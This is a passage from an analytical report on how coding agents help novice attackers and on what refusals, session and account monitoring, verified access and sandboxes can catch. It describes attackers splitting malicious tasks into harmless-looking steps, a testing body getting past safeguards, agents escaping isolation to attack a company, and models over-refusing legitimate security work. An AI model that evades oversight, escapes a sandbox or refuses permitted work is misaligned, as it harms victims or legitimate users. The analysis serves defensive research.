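The model contributes three times as much to the novice's attack, but the totals are equal. This may not have happened on a large scale, because removing technical skill from the score barely changed the accounts' ranking. An easy way to check would be to compare the model's contribution alone across interfaces.

Guru and colleagues also examined how skill relates to the help that attackers get, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Talos. The correlation between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The two findings may be compatible, because a crude tool that works can be nearly as worrying as a polished one. The score also would not measure the difficulties that Talos's novices had in improving their tools.

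The share of attackers' Claude accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose over the year, from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second six. Requests to develop capabilities became less common, while some activities that imply an attacker is already inside a system became more common. Better detection may explain part of the increase. But if attackers are moving from preparation to live operations, more of the help they get from a model will come from its responses to somebody else's network, and less from fixing programs on their own machines.

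### The same loops in skilled hands

Some of the most complete loops on record belong to experienced groups, which would have little reason to automate code repair if it were only a substitute for skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

One group's activities matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a name security researchers use for Russian state hackers. Its agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, then changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. This is a compile-and-test loop in which the security products provide the test. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole email records from at least eight.

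A Chinese-speaking espionage group used a similar loop to search for unknown flaws in security products. Its AI agents formed a theory about a possible flaw, wrote code to exploit it, tried the code on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory and revised it until it worked. One such process yielded more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the operators were still studying computing at university, and one of them had interned at a security company, but neither was a novice in the sense used here.

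These groups could presumably have done much of the work themselves. They gained labour, because an agent can test and revise code all night and work on several problems at once. Novices gain labour too. The person who broke into 600 firewalls, for example, needed it as much as expertise. So when a loop helps a novice, the benefit may not come entirely from replacing missing skill.

The state cases don't refute the claim about novices, because a loop could provide most of the help that novices get and also be very useful to governments. But the cases do make it harder to argue that loops mainly close the gap between novices and governments, since loops help both. A defence that slows the loop would slow both groups.

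The September report also contains evidence of a smaller gap. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, someone who attacks computer systems for political reasons, targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. They used Claude to develop and debug an attack on a test system in a single session, and the attack then worked on at least four real websites. Anthropic argues that intent now distinguishes state groups from other attackers better than sophistication does. However, the hacktivist's own skill is uncertain, because they built a custom scanner and a large search engine for stolen data, and it isn't clear how much of the design came from Claude.

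Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical. Novices whose loops failed would not have been included, whereas Talos did include people whose projects went badly. This difference in selection may explain much of why the two companies disagree about how much skill still matters.

Even among the selected cases, giving AI more of the work did not always make an attack more serious. A person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, and people generally kept control of choosing targets and making money. Anthropic thinks autonomy mainly reduces the cost and labour of each attack, which makes more victims worth attacking. For novices, that may mean more break-ins at poorly defended organisations, while well-defended ones remain out of reach.

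## Why refusals judged one request at a time miss the loop

Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to refuse malicious requests, yet attackers got long runs of help from Claude Code and Codex. OALABS's logs of more than 1,000 sessions contain ten policy blocks. Talos said guardrails "did not provide much protection" in the logs it recovered, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. Talos found no sophisticated evasion techniques, and the pattern held across models and platforms. If attackers didn't need such techniques, part of the problem is probably how little the model can see when it decides whether to refuse.

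### How refusal training works

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it may answer a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it on example requests with preferred answers, adjusting its parameters to make those answers more likely. The preferred answer is a working formula when the request is to repair a spreadsheet formula, and a refusal when the request is to break into a neighbour's email.

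Nobody can write an ideal answer to every request, so developers also use comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score r. In the usual version, the scores predict the choices like this:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

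If a refusal scores 2 points higher than a helpful answer to a harmful request, the formula predicts that people will prefer the refusal about 88% of the time. The developer then has the language model answer many requests and adjusts it to earn higher scores. Contractors do some of the human work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers who help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

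A model rewarded only for declining would learn to decline everything. Developers therefore also train on requests that sound alarming but deserve an answer, and score a needless refusal below a helpful reply. Which requests the model learns to decline and which it learns to answer depends on the training examples.

In this simple form, the training teaches a model to judge one request and one reply. That works well when the purpose is clear from the request, as it is in the one about the neighbour's email.

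### What a single message leaves out

If the photo-sorting script had been copying photos from a stolen laptop, the missing-library error and the correct reply would have been the same. The harm depends on whose photos they are, and the AI can't tell that from the error or the code.

Most messages in a compile-and-test loop are like this. We can express the problem with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability:

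odds after the message = odds before × (how often malicious projects produce it ÷ how often honest projects produce it)

Suppose one coding project in 1,000 is malicious, and missing libraries are equally common in malicious and honest projects. A request for help with a missing library then has the same 0.1% chance of coming from a malicious project as any other request. A model that refused all such requests would turn away 999 honest users for every attacker.

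Other messages may be slightly suspicious. Suppose a project produces twenty messages, each 1.3 times as likely to come from a malicious project as from an honest one. One message raises the probability that the project is malicious from 0.1% to 0.13%, which would not justify a refusal. All twenty together, if they are independent evidence, raise it to about 16%, but judging each message separately misses this combined effect.

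A judge who reads the whole conversation can do better than one who judges each request alone when the evidence is spread thinly over many messages. But if every message has a ratio of exactly 1, reading all twenty is no better than reading one. In that case, only information from outside the text, such as who the user is or who owns the target, would help.

Mistakes also accumulate when a model judges each message separately. Suppose it objects to 5% of messages in malicious projects and 0.5% in honest ones, independently each time. Over twenty rounds, it would object at least once in 64% of the malicious projects and nearly 10% of the honest ones. A false alarm rate that seems tolerable for single questions would annoy many programmers over a long session, so the developer has a reason to make the model less likely to object to any one message.

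### The tests in *Script Kiddie Uplift*

Before the novice study described earlier, Che and colleagues tested how models respond when a harmful project is split into ordinary-looking steps. They designed eight tasks that a low-skill attacker might realistically try, covering five of the categories of attacker behaviour in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Experts checked that each step was feasible. The researchers then tested ten models from four families, all from around mid-2025.

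The models rarely refused the steps, but the same models recognised the safety concern in a separate evaluation. This suggests at least some of the failure comes from how models act during a task rather than from ignorance of what is harmful. A model may miss a problem while writing a working function that it would recognise if asked only to look for one. It may also need to see more of the project than one step contains. More suspicion of individual steps might help if the model is overlooking the problem, but would do little if the step doesn't contain enough information to reveal it.

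Most of the models also produced functionally complete code, and the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini were the closest to ready for use. The result supports the concern about judging one request at a time. It is weaker support for the view that the compile-and-test loop gives novices most of their help, because code that is complete at the first attempt needs less repair, and a user can get a project in small pieces without any of them being a repair.

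### How developers test refusals now

Many tests of agents, like simple refusal training, consider only one request at a time. *Helpful to a Fault* notes that existing benchmarks for agent misuse largely consist of single instructions, which leaves a gap in measuring how agents end up helping over several turns. It introduces an automated test that runs for many turns and uses other models to judge which phases of an illicit plan the agent has completed.

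Anthropic's September 2026 card describes a test of malicious requests in Claude Code, where the model has the usual tools for editing files and running commands. The test uses 61 requests that break the company's rules, such as requests to create malware, and 61 that Claude should help with, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each request ten times, for 1,220 runs per model.

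| | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Dual-use requests are those that could serve either an attacker or a defender. The results are for the models alone, without the other safeguards Anthropic adds in ordinary use. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that can block an exchange even if the main model would have allowed it. So an attacker using the public product, Fable 5.1, should meet more resistance than the table indicates.

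However, these figures probably overstate how reliably Claude refuses in a compile-and-test loop. All 61 malicious requests violate the rules as written, so the test doesn't cover projects whose purpose never appears in the text. The card also gives one refusal rate per model and doesn't explain how it counts runs in which Claude starts the work and objects halfway through. A refusal after an hour of successful repairs protects the victim much less than one at the start.

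An average refusal rate of 90.3% could also arise in different ways. Mythos 5.1 might always refuse 55 of the requests and never refuse the other six, or it might refuse each request about nine times in ten. In the first case, Anthropic has a few specific gaps to close. In the second, whether an attacker gets help depends partly on luck. The models' rates are also hard to rank with so few requests, since the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 amounts to about four requests.

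Opus 5 came last at refusing malicious requests in Claude Code, but first in a second test on the same card, in which models operated a computer. Opus 5 refused 94% of that test's 112 harmful tasks, which involved surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, and Mythos 5.1 refused 86%. A model's refusal rate therefore depends a good deal on the kind of work and the choice of examples. According to *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, similarly refused all 150 malicious requests in one coding test but did worse in Claude Code.

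Anthropic also tests some longer conversations, and in its tests of election-related misuse, Claude models did worse in these than on single requests. All five recent models compared responded harmlessly to single requests at least 99.67% of the time, but they responded appropriately in only 88% to 93% of conversations with several turns. The longer tests were adversarial and used a different scoring standard, so length may not explain the whole drop. In one conversation, Mythos 5.1 repeatedly declined to produce a list of fake supporters, but its refusals described how someone could construct one. Anthropic noted that this could save the user effort, yet a test that counted only refusals would have scored every one of those turns as a success.

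The three big developers' results are hard to compare. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs. Testing longer runs addresses the weakness directly, but we can't tell from a comparison with the previous model how often the new one fails. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* likewise reports its automated safety test results as changes from an earlier model. If the earlier model refused 85% of malicious requests, a ten-point improvement would leave 5% that the new model doesn't refuse, but if the earlier model refused only 40%, it would leave 50%.

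### What refusals still achieve

Refusals may work better against novices than against other attackers. A novice who needs the model to plan a whole project has to describe it, while someone who knows how to divide up the project can ask for a specific function without explaining what it is for. Refusals made participants less efficient in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, and in the university contest most refusals went to people with little experience using AI.

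When an agent runs the loop, the model may also have more information for judging what the user is doing. If the user compiles and tests the code, the model sees only what the user pastes in. An agent that has to decide whether a program works needs some idea of what the program should do, and it sees the files it opens and the machines it connects to. If it is acting on somebody else's network, the results of its commands may show this. Evidence from real attacks suggests that models often continue even with this information available.

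Judging one turn at a time is also a choice about training. A chat model normally receives the earlier conversation, up to a length limit, each time it replies. A developer can therefore train the model on whole conversations and reward it for declining the fifteenth message because of something in the third. OpenAI credits new safety training for GPT-6 Astra's greater robustness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models did, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work.

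A question about purpose takes an honest user a few seconds to answer, and the answer gives the model evidence that no error message contains. But an attacker can lie, and the model usually can't check. A professional tester with a client's permission and an intruder without it may describe their work in the same words. Anthropic reported in its September card that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A model that never accepted such claims would be of little use to professional testers.

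Training on long runs is also harder than training on single requests. If a run of 400 actions ends badly, one low score for the whole run doesn't show which action the model should have declined. Developers can have people or models mark the point where the user's purpose became clear, but judges may disagree about that point, and reading long runs takes time. Even an objection made at the right point may come late. The novice whom Talos saw building a tool for flooding websites already had a working version when the model began to object. If the user opens a new conversation, the model may start without the old one, unless another part of the system stores it.

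Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes a framework for deciding which security requests a model should refuse, and calls judging individual prompts "necessary, but not sufficient". The framework judges each prompt without the user's history. Irregular admits this could miss an attack whose parts look harmless, and cites the state-sponsored espionage campaign of 2025 as an example. Experts currently have to label requests for the framework by hand, so a developer would need to automate that step before using it on ordinary traffic.

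### The cost to defenders

Making models refuse more could also hinder defenders, who do much of the same work as attackers. They look for flaws in software, write code to confirm that a flaw is real and test whether their own security products detect attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the same AI abilities speed up finding and fixing flaws but may also lower the barrier for attackers.

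Honest users also vastly outnumber attackers, so even a small error rate affects many of them. Suppose that one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a model refuses 90.3% of those and fails to help with 1.6% of the rest, as Mythos 5.1 did in the Claude Code test. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse about 90 malicious ones and fail to help with about 1,600 honest ones, so about 95% of the people it turned away would be honest. The failure rate for honest users should be lower in practice, because Anthropic chose sensitive requests for the test.

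The trade-off is fairly clear in recent models. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, it helped with dual-use and harmless security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest. But in the table above, Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and completed more of the legitimate ones, so better judgement can sometimes improve both.

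Safeguards outside the model have the same problem. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varied widely between users, because most sessions have nothing to do with security. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The new model was therefore hardly an upgrade for security researchers.

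Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. By September, Fable 5.1 caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and let all users look for flaws in source code. Its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The company also offers a version with looser limits to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable and an application process for Mythos. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so it can refuse more kinds of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

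Both approaches use information about the user, which can help when attackers and legitimate users send the same request. They can still fail, because an attacker may look respectable or take over a vetted account, and a volunteer who maintains free software may never apply.

### Attackers who change models

Attackers can also switch to other models. Schneier doubts that guardrails will work in the long run because people will pass around smaller open models that have none. He considers such models, especially groups of them working together, just as good as the leading companies' products. The lag AISI measured suggests he overstates how good they are.

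For a novice, though, a model several months old may be good enough. The coding agent that solved all of RAND's challenges dates from April 2026. If open-weight models still lag by the 6 to 10 months that AISI found in 2025, they would reach the same level between October 2026 and February 2027. Refusals by the leading companies can't prevent that, but they can delay novices' access to any added capabilities of the newest models.

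Many of the attackers in the recovered logs were still using Claude, Codex or Gemini, although open models were available. They may have preferred the better models, or the convenience of a ready-made coding agent. Or refusals may have interrupted them too rarely to make switching worth the trouble. If so, stricter refusals would push some of them to weaker models, and how much help they lost would depend on how much weaker those models were. In the earlier calculation using measured repair rates, the weaker model finished the six-step project far less often than the stronger one, even with a loop.

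## What monitoring of whole sessions and accounts can catch

A refusal depends on what the model can tell from a request, but the company that runs the model can examine the request, the whole session, everything the account has done, and other accounts that seem to belong to the same person.

In the example of the photos from the stolen laptop, the request may contain only an error about a missing library, while the session shows that the photo folder has someone else's name. The account's history may include a question from the day before about getting past a laptop's login screen. A second account with the same payment card may be used to write advertisements for used laptops. Widening the monitoring at each step adds evidence, but it also covers more of what honest customers do.

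| Level | What the company examines | When it can act | Cost in privacy and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One message and its answer | Before the user gets the answer | A short pause, and no need to store the text |
| Session | A whole conversation or agent run | Partway through, once there is enough evidence | Repeated checks of a growing record, kept at least until the session ends |
| Account | All of a customer's sessions | Often after a review, which may take days | Weeks or months of stored conversations, which staff may read |
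| Linked accounts | Accounts that share payment details, devices or habits | Usually after an investigation | Personal data from several customers, some of whom may have nothing to do with the attacker |

Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider doesn't store some business customers' conversations. This protects the customers' privacy but leaves little history to examine. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company blocks individual suspicious requests from these customers, in addition to the limits it can place on any account.

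### How suspicion builds up

Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to take each step in a project. By Bayes' rule, each step doubles the odds that the account is malicious. One step leaves the probability at 0.02%, but ten independent steps raise it to about 9%, and twenty to 99%.

With five steps per session, a monitor that keeps the account's history reaches 99% by the end of the fourth session, while one that resets each session never exceeds 0.3%.

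This works only if the steps are independent, and many steps in a compile-and-test loop are not. If somebody asks for a program that scans a network, nineteen further requests to fix it add little evidence beyond the first request. If twenty steps amount to only five independent pieces of evidence, the probability is 0.3%.

Honest people who do the same work as attackers also limit what monitoring can reveal. For example, there might be ten professional security testers for every attacker, whose steps look exactly like the attacker's.

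| Independent steps | Probability of an attacker, no testers | Probability of an attacker, ten testers per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 15 | 77% | 9% |
| 20 | 99% | 9% |

With the ten testers included, the probability can't exceed 1 in 11, however long the monitoring continues. Monitoring eventually rules out nearly everyone who doesn't do security work, but it can't distinguish the attacker from the testers.

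### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's million accounts belong to attackers. A detector that catches 90% of attackers and flags 0.1% of honest users will flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest users, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts will belong to attackers.

If the company banned every flagged account, it would remove eleven honest customers for each attacker. Reviewing each alarm for half an hour instead would take one person about 14 weeks.

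A second, slower check can help. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and clears 95% of the false ones, 81 attackers and 50 honest users remain flagged, so most of the flagged accounts are now malicious. But the second check has to use different evidence or better judgement, because otherwise a security tester who looked like an attacker to the first detector may look like one to the second.

The company can also match its response to its confidence that an account is malicious. An 8% chance is too low for a ban, but it may justify asking the user what a project is for or watching the next session more closely.

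### A test of defences with memory

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a monitor does better when it remembers a user's earlier requests. Most earlier work on such defences, which researchers call stateful, concerned attacks on image-recognition systems.

The test set *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* measures how much a strong model with safeguards helps someone who otherwise has only a weak open-weight model without them. The baseline is therefore the weak model, not the internet. The test set also measures whether the company running the strong model could detect the misuse.

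Brown and colleagues wanted questions that weak models got wrong, guarded models refused, and strong models could answer when they didn't refuse. Most existing test questions failed at least one of the first two criteria, so the team generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

They then tried to detect users who sought this forbidden help through requests that each looked harmless. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Llama Guard, a small model built to flag unsafe text, had an AUC of only 0.60 on single requests. Training it on examples of this kind of misuse raised its AUC to 0.76.

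| Detector | AUC on single requests | AUC with memory of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, after training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The version with memory kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, from a history of 10 to 400, and had a model judge them together. This took little storage and one extra model call. Memory helped the larger model much more than the smaller one, so current models, which are far stronger than both, could probably make better use of a user's history.

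An AUC of 0.86 is still far too low for a company with a million accounts. If the scores of honest and malicious users form bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC will catch about 6% of attackers when set to flag only 0.1% of honest users. To catch 90% at that false-alarm rate, it would need an AUC of about 0.999. False alarms also rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic.

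The test was harder than everyday monitoring in one way, because the harmless requests also came from questions about dangerous subjects. Most real customers never ask about those subjects, so they should be easier to clear. The result is probably a better guide to how a monitor would treat security professionals, who do ask about them.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about compile-and-test loops, because its tasks are questions with fixed answers and didn't require anyone to run or repair code. An agent's session contains commands, files and results that might give a detector more information, but it also contains many routine errors that reveal nothing.

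The large developers have since described the same problem and deployed their own defences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a threat in which a user combines permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful project, and says OpenAI now assesses risk for whole operations and campaigns. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published detection and false alarm rates for whole accounts that we could compare with the benchmark.

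### What the providers run

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a working system. While the model writes an answer, activation classifiers check its internal activity for patterns that often precede harmful content. If they detect one, the system pauses the answer until another check determines whether to block it. OpenAI uses these classifiers in higher-risk cases on the two more capable GPT-5.6 models.

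Every conversation also goes through a fast classifier that picks out messages about security or biology. A slower model then judges whether those answers fall into a forbidden category. This is the two-stage arrangement from the alarm calculation.

Other automated systems look for patterns across conversations. When an account passes certain thresholds, OpenAI reviews it further, sometimes with human staff. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, impose stricter blocks on it, invite the user to apply for verified access, or ban the account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because it can also catch useful defensive work.

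In OpenAI's tests, the two-stage system flagged 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples, compared with 94.8% in biology. The examples were deliberately hard, so the system may catch a larger share of real misuse. But OpenAI didn't publish a false alarm rate, so we can't tell how many honest users the system would flag for each attacker. OpenAI also reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The increase could come from blocking more attackers, more honest users, or both.

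OpenAI is less worried about isolated failures of these safeguards because it thinks meaningful help with cyberattacks takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns". An attack that long soon becomes prohibitively difficult if the attacker has to get past the safeguards separately at each turn. For example, if a monitor independently misses each harmful step 19.4% of the time, only 0.7% of attackers will get three such steps past it.

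This reasoning depends on the assumption that the loop provides most of the help, at least for serious attacks, but OpenAI gives no data to support that assumption. It also depends on one failure not making the next more likely. In every round of its tests before the model's release, AISI found ways past the cyber safeguards that worked across many requests, including in long agent runs. Finding them often took only hours. OpenAI worked to fix the problems AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones. The testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could see how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

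With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI connected account history more closely to the checks on new requests. Accounts it considers higher risk get stricter refusals, and its monitors use more context when checking them. OpenAI can therefore act on a suspicion before it is sure enough to ban an account, without restricting most other users. But a security tester it wrongly considers high risk will find the model much less useful.

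Anthropic's real-time blocking focuses on individual requests. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes default blocks on activities with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

After studying 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic had updated its classifiers and expanded its probes, which are detectors that typically read a model's internal activity. In June 2026 the company was still developing signals for misuse spread over many steps of an agent's work.

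The study suggests that such signals should not be based only on the number of suspicious techniques. The number of techniques an attacker used had a correlation of only 0.27 with the attacker's risk score, so it explained about 7% of the variation. The findings can help a company decide which attackers to investigate first, but they don't show how to tell an attacker from an honest tester, because every account in the study was malicious.

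### Verified access for security work

Both companies now offer looser limits to security professionals who prove who they are. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why with an example. A user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it.

Verification can also make monitoring of unverified accounts more informative. With ten testers for every attacker, the monitor in the earlier example could never put the probability that a user was an attacker above 9%. That limit rises to 50% if nine of the ten testers move into a verified programme, leaving one for each attacker, but only to 17% if half of them move. So a programme will do little to improve monitoring of ordinary accounts if most professionals find it too slow or intrusive to join.

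Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers.

| Tier | Main purpose | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
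| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, attacks that knock services offline, and anything the user says is malicious. Members can still have permitted work blocked by mistake.

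Members give up some privacy, because Anthropic requires their data to be available for monitoring and, by default, its staff must be able to review automated flags. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can keep zero data retention. Approval normally covers work on a member's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' networks needs separate permission.

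OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, is similar. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and bank-style identity checks. They also need a physical security key to sign in, which makes an account harder to steal. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, loosens the limits on some models but not on GPT-6 Astra, for which users need the higher tier.

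Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. It didn't say how many people this affected, or whether any of them had been given access by mistake.

A genuine record of security work doesn't rule out crime either. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies, and had also broken into and extorted both. Bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access, so this attacker might have had convincing evidence to offer. The identity check may still deter such people, since it would link their crimes to their real names.

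### Stolen accounts and late bans

An attacker can also avoid identity checks by using somebody else's account. Many customers reach a model with an API key, a code that identifies the customer's software and is used to bill them. Anthropic reports that one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed the malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic.

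When an attacker uses an honest customer's account, its history can count in the attacker's favour. That history may still help if the monitor looks for sudden changes. An accountancy firm that starts testing other companies' login pages deserves a closer look, but a software company that does so may have just hired a security team. Network addresses can also mislead, as in OALABS's case, where the attacker ran agents from somebody else's server.

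Blocking a stolen account also hurts its owner. If an organisation using OpenAI's API doesn't label requests by individual user, OpenAI can respond to suspicious activity by cutting off the whole organisation's access to the affected models. If the organisation does label them, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings.

Shorter-lived keys would limit the damage. Anthropic currently requires keys in the Defense Access tier to expire within seven days, and will stop allowing keys there after 15 December 2026. An attacker could not have used such a key for three weeks, although one who still had access to the owner's systems might have stolen its replacement. The rule covers only members of the programme, and attackers can steal keys from any customer.

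Attackers also use more than one provider. One group in Anthropic's report stole keys for several companies' models from a single AI vendor. In the earlier example, twenty independent steps with one provider raised the probability that the user was an attacker to 99%. If the attacker splits those steps equally between two providers, each provider's estimate reaches only 9%. The providers could combine their evidence, but they would have to share information about customers, most of whom are innocent. Anthropic shares findings from its investigations with other companies and the authorities, but usually after the attack has taken place.

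Bans often come too late for the first victims. Anthropic describes criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters who went from entering one company's systems to stealing its data in bulk within hours. In another intrusion, they went from one stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic banned the accounts it connected to the group and worked with victims to repair the damage. This may have prevented later attacks, but a review that takes days would finish after thefts like these were over.

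Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period the report covers, and notes that they have stronger safeguards. Those safeguards may have kept attackers away, but Fable became available only in June 2026, only a restricted group could use Mythos, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

If an attacker spends weeks building something on their own machine, the AI company has weeks of history to examine before anyone is harmed, but the errors the project produces may reveal little about its purpose. An agent inside a victim's network leaves much clearer evidence, but the company may have only a few hours to act on it.

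## What limits on where code runs can and cannot do

Unlike monitoring, a limit on running code can take away something the attacker needs even if no one notices the attack. How much it takes away depends on who controls the machine.

In hosted execution, an AI company runs an agent's code on its own computers. The company decides what the machine can connect to, which programs it contains and how long it runs, and it can log every command. In local execution, the commands run on the user's computer, even if the model runs on the company's servers. The user then has final control over what the agent can do on that computer.

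A user sorting the holiday photos with a hosted agent would upload them and later download the sorted folders. A local agent works on the originals, so a mistake could delete them. The sandbox around a local agent exists mainly to prevent such accidents. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes it as a boundary that lets Codex work by itself "without giving it unrestricted access to your machine". The sandbox does little to protect other people from an attacker, who can give the agent permission to contact another network.

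### What coding agents can do by default

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex worked in mid-2026. The hosted version first connects to the internet to install the software a project needs. The agent then starts work offline, without the passwords and keys used during setup. The local version also has no network access by default and can change files only in its working folder and a few temporary ones. It asks the user before exceeding these limits.

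Claude Code relies more on user approval. According to Anthropic, most of its tools that make network requests require approval in Manual mode. It also has a hosted version that runs in a virtual machine in the cloud, according to InfoQ (2025).

Some hosted sandboxes have network access. The ones OpenAI provides for developers who build their own agents allow outgoing connections by default.

| | Where the code runs | Internet access by default |
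|---|---|---|
| Codex, hosted | OpenAI's computers | On during setup, off once the agent starts |
| Codex, local | The user's computer | Off, and Codex asks before connecting |
| Claude Code, local, Manual mode | The user's computer | Most requests need the user's approval |
| OpenAI's sandboxes for developers | OpenAI's computers | On |

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains why hosted Codex works offline. A web page might contain hidden instructions that the agent obeys, or the agent might leak private code, install malware or copy material the user has no licence for. These are mostly dangers to the user. OpenAI says its controls also reduce misuse, but they seem designed mainly for honest customers.

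Approval requests have the same weakness, because in an attack the attacker is the one approving them. OpenAI also offers automatic review, in which a second model checks requests for signs of data theft or attempts to find passwords. It can approve low-risk actions without interrupting the user, and it blocks the most dangerous ones. If a provider required this review for everyone, it might restrain some attackers, but it is currently optional for individual users and examines only actions that would otherwise need approval.

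Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

### What each limit would remove

| Limit on hosted execution | Effect on live operations | Effect on development | Cost to ordinary programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
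| No internet access | The agent can't reach the target | Mostly continues | Missing packages, and online features they can't test |
| Fewer tools | Weaker agent | Weaker agent | Some projects won't run |
| Shorter runs | Long attacks stop early | Little effect on small programs | Large jobs stop early too |
| No execution | The user must run each command | The user must run each test | They must do the same |

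Blocking internet access hinders live operations much more than development, because an offline agent can't reach a victim's network but can still write and test code. In the photo script, the agent can fix the January 1970 folder offline. Only the missing library needs a connection, and hosted Codex can often install libraries during setup. An attacker could develop a program the same way, then download it and use it elsewhere. Among the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied, more than ten times as many used Claude to develop capabilities as used it to move through a victim's network. A network block would therefore leave in place much of the help these accounts got.

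Ordinary programmers quickly notice when a coding agent can't use the internet. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wanted hosted Codex to run a project's tests and fix the failures, and asked, "Is this even possible?" Another suggested installing the packages during setup, but a third still got errors from one package. Until June 2025, the hosted agent couldn't use the internet while it worked. When OpenAI added internet access as an option, its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of "complex tradeoffs" (Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*).

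A list of approved websites is a compromise between full internet access and none. OpenAI's list covers common sources of software packages, so an agent can fetch a library but can't connect to just any company's website. But a programmer building a tool that checks train times couldn't test it until somebody added the railway's website to the list.
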